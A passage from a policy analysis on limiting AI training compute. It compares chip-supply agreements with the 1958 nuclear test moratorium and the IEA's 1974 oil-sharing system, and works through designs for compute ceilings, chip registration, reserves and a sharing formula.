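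The halt lasted almost three years, but the governments never agreed on inspections. The US government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered his country's relative weakness. During the halt, both countries' militaries pressed to resume testing.

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. President Kennedy said it had done so "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). The United States tested underground two weeks later but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. During 1961 and 1962 the two countries tested more than 200 weapons.

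Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) attributes the Soviet decision to resume testing to the deadlock over inspection, while Burr and Montford give more weight to military pressure. The two causes reinforced each other, because a government under pressure to resume would not lose a working inspection system by doing so.

The moratorium is only weak evidence against agreements with an end date, because it was an informal halt without agreed terms for renewal. It is better evidence that a state can prepare in secret for the end of a pause and get months ahead of its rival. During a chip shortage, a state might secretly design a large training run, stockpile memory and reserve space in new data centres.

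In 1963 the three governments agreed on a narrower treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground. Fearon points out that the treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect atmospheric tests from a distance and respond in kind. The closest equivalent for AI would be a loose ceiling on training, which a state could break only at a very large site.

### Designs that could carry a limit through recovery

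A fixed term with a review should shorten negotiations, because neither side would be accepting the limits forever. But it also creates a date on which the agreement can collapse, and both sides might stockpile chips in case it did. The trade truce of October 2025 had a one-year term, and its future was still unsettled thirteen months later.

New chip factories take long enough to build that governments can see a recovery coming. They could agree to settle the agreement's next term a year before large plants were due to open, when neither side yet had the chips that would make leaving attractive. A new government might still withdraw, and a five-year shortage would span at least one American presidential election. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, mention the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as recent cases in which a successor did not honour an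 earlier government's agreement.

If a ceiling on training compute rose on a schedule that matched growth in the chip stock, complying would never become harder. But the largest permitted training runs would produce more capable models each year, especially if algorithms also became six times as efficient annually.

| Yearly rise in the ceiling | Yearly increase in the cost of complying, if chips grow 2.5 times | Yearly growth of the largest legal run, counting better algorithms |
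|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4v | 6 times |
| 1.6 times | 0.2v | 9.6 times |
| 2.5 times | None | 15 times |

A schedule would also spare governments from negotiating each increase. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto a lasting change to the thresholds, so a government that wanted a higher ceiling might have to choose between obeying the old one and leaving the agreement. But a schedule relies on a forecast. Its ceiling would seem too low to a state whose chip supply recovered much faster than expected, and too high to one that became more afraid of AI.

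Requiring every new chip to be registered as a condition of sale would stop the recovery from creating a large new stock of untracked chips. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would submit a register of their larger clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. If monitors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

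The registration rule would have to be in force before the first new chips left the factory. Suppliers would resist it if the recovery ended in a glut, and China would have to admit monitors to its own factories. A state could still leave the agreement and keep all the chips it had registered.

Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features for new chips to take two to five years to develop. They think adding them to existing chips could take one to two years if governments already tracked those chips. If engineers began this work early in the shortage, the first chips from rebuilt factories could include such features.

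The political difficulty is that governments would have to spend money and expose secrets for a limit that hardly restrained anyone yet. In 1958 the nuclear powers halted nuclear tests before agreeing on inspection, which made that agreement much less urgent. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring the first inspections to take place before the limit takes effect. Even then, a state might leave because the inspections had shown it how far behind it was.

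Registration is the most urgent of the four, because governments can renegotiate a ceiling later but would struggle to find chips they had not recorded. A fixed term would then help them agree on the ceiling.

### Whether the limit could outlast the shortage

Institutions can keep an agreement going after the original reasons for it have weakened. Fearon notes that having a formal trade system made governments more reluctant to let world trade talks fail, because each feared being blamed for damaging the system. An AI agreement with its own inspectors, register and regular meetings might gain some of the same protection. Coffee exporters and importers kept renewing their cooperation for about twenty-five years, but the United States lost interest once Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War had ended.

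Some companies might also come to prefer the limit. A developer whose models were already near it would face less danger from a rival with more chips, and firms that sold monitoring equipment would want inspections to continue. The heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, so industry opposition is not certain.

But the recovery would also give some groups reasons to oppose the limits. Companies that had spent billions on new factories would need customers, and armed forces would want to use the new chips. The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011) describes how weapons establishments pushed to resume nuclear testing as soon as the 1958 moratorium began.

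The 1963 treaty dealt with such opposition by making concessions. America's military chiefs accepted it on conditions that included further nuclear testing, which the weapons laboratories could do underground. This weakened the treaty considerably, since underground tests became routine and the arms race continued.

A ceiling on each training run would be a similar compromise with the chip industry, because manufacturers could still sell every chip they made. A cap on total compute would leave new factories with far fewer buyers for their chips, so it would probably face much stronger opposition once supply recovered.

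## Whether the 1974 oil-sharing system is a model for sharing scarce compute

A chip shortage makes limits harder to agree if each government responds by grabbing whatever chips it can. Oil importers grabbed what oil they could in 1973, and a year later sixteen of them signed a treaty on how to share it in the next emergency. A similar treaty for compute might give governments less reason to hoard chips, and it could require those receiving shared chips to accept conditions on training.

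### What the 1974 agreement required

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers cut their oil output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. World supply fell by 7 to 9 percent, depending on the estimate. *Punctuated equilibrium in the energy regime complex* (Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf, 2011) describes how the importers made matters worse. Some restricted their own petroleum exports, some pressed oil companies for special treatment, and companies from the larger countries bid up prices. The official price of a barrel rose from $3 before the war to $12 by the end of December (Gottlieb, *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*).

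The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* created the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974. Each member had to hold enough oil reserves to last 60 days without net imports, and the members later raised this to 90 days. Each also had to keep a plan ready for cutting consumption and to give up oil in an emergency if it had more than its share.

An emergency begins when the group loses, or can expect to lose, 7 percent of the oil it normally consumes. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the loss reaches 12 percent. If a single member loses more than 7 percent, it absorbs the first 7 percent itself and the others make up the rest.

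The founders wanted the system to start almost automatically, because in 1973 any one government could have blocked a joint response. According to the IEA's own history, the agency's staff decide whether supply has fallen far enough to trigger the system. Members must then act within 24 days unless about three-quarters of them, with at least 60 percent of the votes, decide otherwise.

The agreement sets how much oil each member may keep:

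supply right = permitted consumption − member's share of the reserve drawdown

Permitted consumption is normal consumption after the compulsory cut. The drawdown is the gap between what the group may consume and the oil it has. Members share the drawdown in proportion to the reserves they must hold. A member with more oil than its supply right gives up the excess, and a member with less receives the difference.

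Suppose country A consumes 10 million barrels a day and imports 4 million of them, while country B consumes 5 million and imports them all. Exporters cut B's imports by 1.5 million barrels a day but don't cut A's. Together, the two countries have lost 10 percent of their supply, which is enough to start sharing.

| Million barrels a day | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 5 | 15 |
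| Permitted consumption, after the 7 percent cut | 9.3 | 4.65 | 13.95 |
| Oil available | 10 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Share of the reserve drawdown | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Supply right | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.5 |
| Result | Gives 0.9 | Receives 0.9 | |

Both countries end up consuming 93 percent of what they normally would, even though only B lost imports. Exporters therefore gain little by singling out one member. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, pointed out in 1981 that the United States would have to give up oil in most disruptions. The United States would benefit in a case like 1973, when exporters targeted it.

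The agreement contains no formal sanctions. But each member's share is calculated as if it held its required reserves and had cut its consumption, so a member that did neither would receive no extra oil.

### Why members did not share oil in 1979

Iran's oil exports virtually stopped at the end of 1978, during the Iranian revolution. World production fell by about 4 percent, so the group as a whole never reached the 7 percent threshold. In March 1979 the members agreed to reduce demand by 2 million barrels a day, about 5 percent of their consumption, but the promise was not legally binding and set no targets for individual countries.

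Gottlieb describes members buying whatever they could on the open market and making private deals with producers. American oil demand rose by 1.4 percent in the first quarter. By the IEA's figures, its members' stocks grew from 113 days of net imports in July 1979 to 138 a year later, although lower imports may explain part of the increase. Prices roughly doubled during 1979.

In May, Sweden asked the IEA to start sharing when its supply was 7.7 percent below normal, but the governing board found too little support for the request. According to the IEA's history, the shortfall was caused by a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries and Swedish price controls, and soon eased. Gottlieb reports that the board feared sharing might itself cause panic and hoarding. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A Crisis of Oil Information*, oil companies declined to supply enough oil until Sweden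 relaxed its price controls, because they would have had to sell at a loss. A British minister later told Parliament that two IEA members had suffered shortfalls above 7 percent in these years without the sharing system starting (Hansard, 1982).

*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) explains such scrambles as a collective action problem. Importers would all have paid less if they had all bought less, but each feared running short if it held back alone. Keohane thinks international agencies can help by giving governments reliable information and a place to bargain. His earlier article, *International agencies and the art of the possible*, found that the IEA relied on informal persuasion rather than its emergency powers in 1979 and 1980.

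Persuasion seemed to work better after Iraq and Iran went to war in September 1980. The war removed about 4 million barrels a day from the market, and the IEA urged companies to use their stocks and avoid panic buying. Prices rose to about $40 a barrel, but the worst was over by January. Gottlieb attributes this mostly to a recession, large stocks and new producers outside OPEC, the exporters' cartel. He argues that a sharing system for something as vital as oil needs a dominant member that can supply the others, as the United States could until around 1970.

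Gottlieb's argument is more encouraging for compute than for oil. The United States imported about half its oil in 1979, but it now receives most of the world's new AI compute and could keep its allies supplied if it chose to.

### Releasing reserves instead, from 1991 to 2026

The members concluded from the 1979 shortage that a shortfall much smaller than 7 percent could do serious damage. In 1984 they set up a procedure for releasing reserves earlier, with a political decision required each time. A release puts more oil on the market for anyone to buy, so no government has to hand its own supplies to another. Members coordinated releases in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022.

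The first came in January 1991, as the air war against Iraq began. Oil & Gas Journal's *WHAT IEA HAS TOLD THE OIL MARKET* (1991) says the plan contributed to the fall in prices that followed. Three months earlier, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) had called the 7 percent trigger arbitrary and doubted that members would share.

The largest release began in March 2026, after war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. All 32 IEA members agreed to provide a total of 400 million barrels. The IEA (2026) listed pledges of 426 million, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. By mid-October members had released about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That averages 1.5 million a day since the agreement, compared with the roughly 20 million that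 passed through the strait each day before the war. The IEA said that reopening the strait mattered more than the release.

The release did not prevent a fuel crisis. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that diesel prices had reached records in many markets by October, partly because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. About 70 percent of the pledged oil was crude, which is little help when refining capacity is short. The members agreed that month to release the remaining oil faster and prioritize diesel. Prices might have risen further without the release, but there is no way to observe by how much.

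The reserves had not run out either. Members had about 1.1 billion barrels left in emergency stocks, according to *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reported a federal watchdog's warning that the American reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size.

The shortage also strained relations between allies. In September, President Trump said he supported banning diesel exports. Blum (2026) argued in *Why Trump banning diesel exports would upset the U.S. oil sector* that a ban would slow American refining and eventually raise fuel prices. The Atlantic Council's *A diesel export ban could disrupt US supply chains* (2026) warned of consequences for Latin America too.

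On 1 October American officials threatened to cut off diesel exports to France and Germany unless they released more of their reserves, according to *US Threatens Diesel Export Ban to Germany, France* (Anzalone, 2026). The next day the G7 group of large rich democracies agreed to release up to 100 million barrels of diesel and other oil over four months (*325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves*, Xinhua, 2026). Trump ruled out the ban that same day and said he had never seriously considered it, according to *Trump Drops Diesel Export Ban Threat* (Prior, 2026).

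The United States threatened to withhold fuel from two allies even after fifty years of planning for shortages with them. The threat led to a joint release of stocks rather than a trade war. Allies sharing compute would probably have similar disputes.

### What a compute reserve would contain

Computing time can't be stored the way oil can. Chips can be stored, but they soon become outdated. If the world's compute grew 2.5 times in a year, a stockpile equal to 90 days of chip deliveries would hold about 15 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of the mid-2026 installed base. Rivals might also see a stockpile that large as preparation for a breakout.

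The 1974 agreement suggests a better model, because it allows members to count standby oil production towards their reserves. The equivalent for AI would be data centres with spare capacity, but this would be expensive. Keeping 5 percent of the compute outside China idle, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents, would cost nearly $80 billion a year at the rent of $5 an hour used earlier.

Governments could reduce the cost of a chip reserve by letting the chips do low-priority work until an emergency. Interrupting that work would free computing time for hospitals or banks without adding any computing power, so the reserve would in effect be an agreement about which uses to cut first.

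A compute reserve could hold the wrong thing, as an oil reserve does when it holds crude and the shortage is of diesel. Stored processors would be of little use without memory, servers and electricity.

### A trigger and a sharing rule for compute

The IEA measures a shortfall against what its members consumed over the previous year. The same measure would be too slow to detect a compute shortage, because chips keep working after factories stop making them. At the failure rates assumed earlier, total compute would take 5 to 17 months to fall 7 percent below its starting level.

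A better test would compare the compute members have with what they would have had if chipmakers had delivered every confirmed order. A 10 percent shortfall could trigger sharing. If members expected their compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that shortfall about six weeks after supply stopped completely.

A tight market would not trigger compute sharing as long as chipmakers delivered what they had promised. The IEA made a similar distinction in 1980, when its director said normal market fluctuations should not start oil sharing. The 2026 shortage would therefore probably not have counted as an emergency.

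Once sharing began, each member could keep the same fraction of the compute it had expected:

supply right = member's expected compute × (group's actual compute ÷ group's expected compute)

Suppose a disaster cancels all of one quarter's deliveries, 1 million H100-equivalents for A and 1.4 million for B.

| Million H100-equivalents | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at the end of the quarter | 20 | 4 | 24 |
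| Actual | 19 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| Supply right, at 90 percent of expected | 18 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Result | Lends 1 | Borrows 1 | |

A could lend B computing time over the internet without moving any chips. This would be faster than redirecting tankers, but B would have to trust A with its data and rely on A not to cut off access. Members could also share new chips as factories recovered, using the same fractions.

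Like Sweden's oil suppliers, the cloud companies that own most of the chips would resist selling below the market price. The 1974 agreement bases the price of shared oil on comparable commercial sales. Pricing compute the same way would keep suppliers willing to sell, but poorer members might not be able to afford their share during a severe shortage.

The formula would also reward members for ordering more chips than they needed, as customers did when they double-booked chips during the pandemic. Governments similarly inflated their promised oil import targets in 1980 to give themselves a margin of safety. To discourage over-ordering, an inspector could exclude orders unless the buyer had already built a data centre and secured electricity for the chips.

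A compute-sharing system could include a limit on training, much as the oil system included compulsory cuts in consumption. A million borrowed H100-equivalents would be enough for a training run above even the highest proposed ceiling. Members could therefore agree in advance that a ceiling would take effect whenever sharing began. A government could defend this at home as a way to keep essential services running. But the ceiling would end with the emergency unless members had agreed to extend it.

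Most existing plans for sharing chips have purposes other than linking supply to safety rules. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 allows the European Commission, in a declared crisis, to buy chips for member states and to require some chip factories to put urgent orders first. Of the plans described earlier, Belfield's comes closest to making that link, but it controls exports and does not pool a reserve.

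### Sharing with allies while limiting rivals

The International Energy Agency's members were mostly allies worried about the same oil exporters, and Germany having enough oil did not make Japan less safe. The United States and China, however, each worry about what the other will do with its compute, so lending a rival computing time could help it win the race that a training limit is meant to stop.

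Another difference is that most of the major oil exporters were outside the IEA in 1974, while a group made up of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would control most of the advanced chip supply. Its members might see the group as insurance against shortages, but Beijing could see it as more like OPEC, a cartel of suppliers.

Sharing among allies could still make a deal with China easier. Governments that were sure of getting chips would have less reason to hoard them, and Washington could offer China some of the supply without alarming its allies. The members would also need to count their chips and compare order books, which would start the register that a training limit requires.

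The IEA's early history shows how allies can avoid looking like a hostile bloc. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, first wanted an openly anti-OPEC organisation, but the Europeans and Japan refused. France stayed out until 1992 to protect its relations with Arab countries. In the 1974 agreement, members also stated that they did not aim to increase their share of the world's oil during an emergency.

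A similar promise about chips would matter to China. If a disaster cut new output to 10 million H100-equivalents a year, China's usual share of about a tenth would be 1 million. But the US government would have to allow chip sales that it now restricts, just when American companies needed the chips most. Without that promise, an allied sharing system would be more likely to make a deal on training limits harder than easier, because the world's main chip suppliers would be working together to keep China short of chips.

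The reserve's 1.8 million idle H100-equivalents could also be used to exceed any training limit yet proposed, so China would reasonably ask to inspect them before accepting a limit.

Rivals might find it easier to start by sharing information rather than compute. Colgan and colleagues describe a dialogue between oil producers and consumers that began in 1991 and later led to a joint effort by six international organisations to improve oil statistics. The IEA also signed cooperation agreements with China, India and Russia in the 1990s. The United States and China could begin by regularly sharing figures on chip output and expected deliveries, which would help each tell a real shortage from stockpiling by the other.
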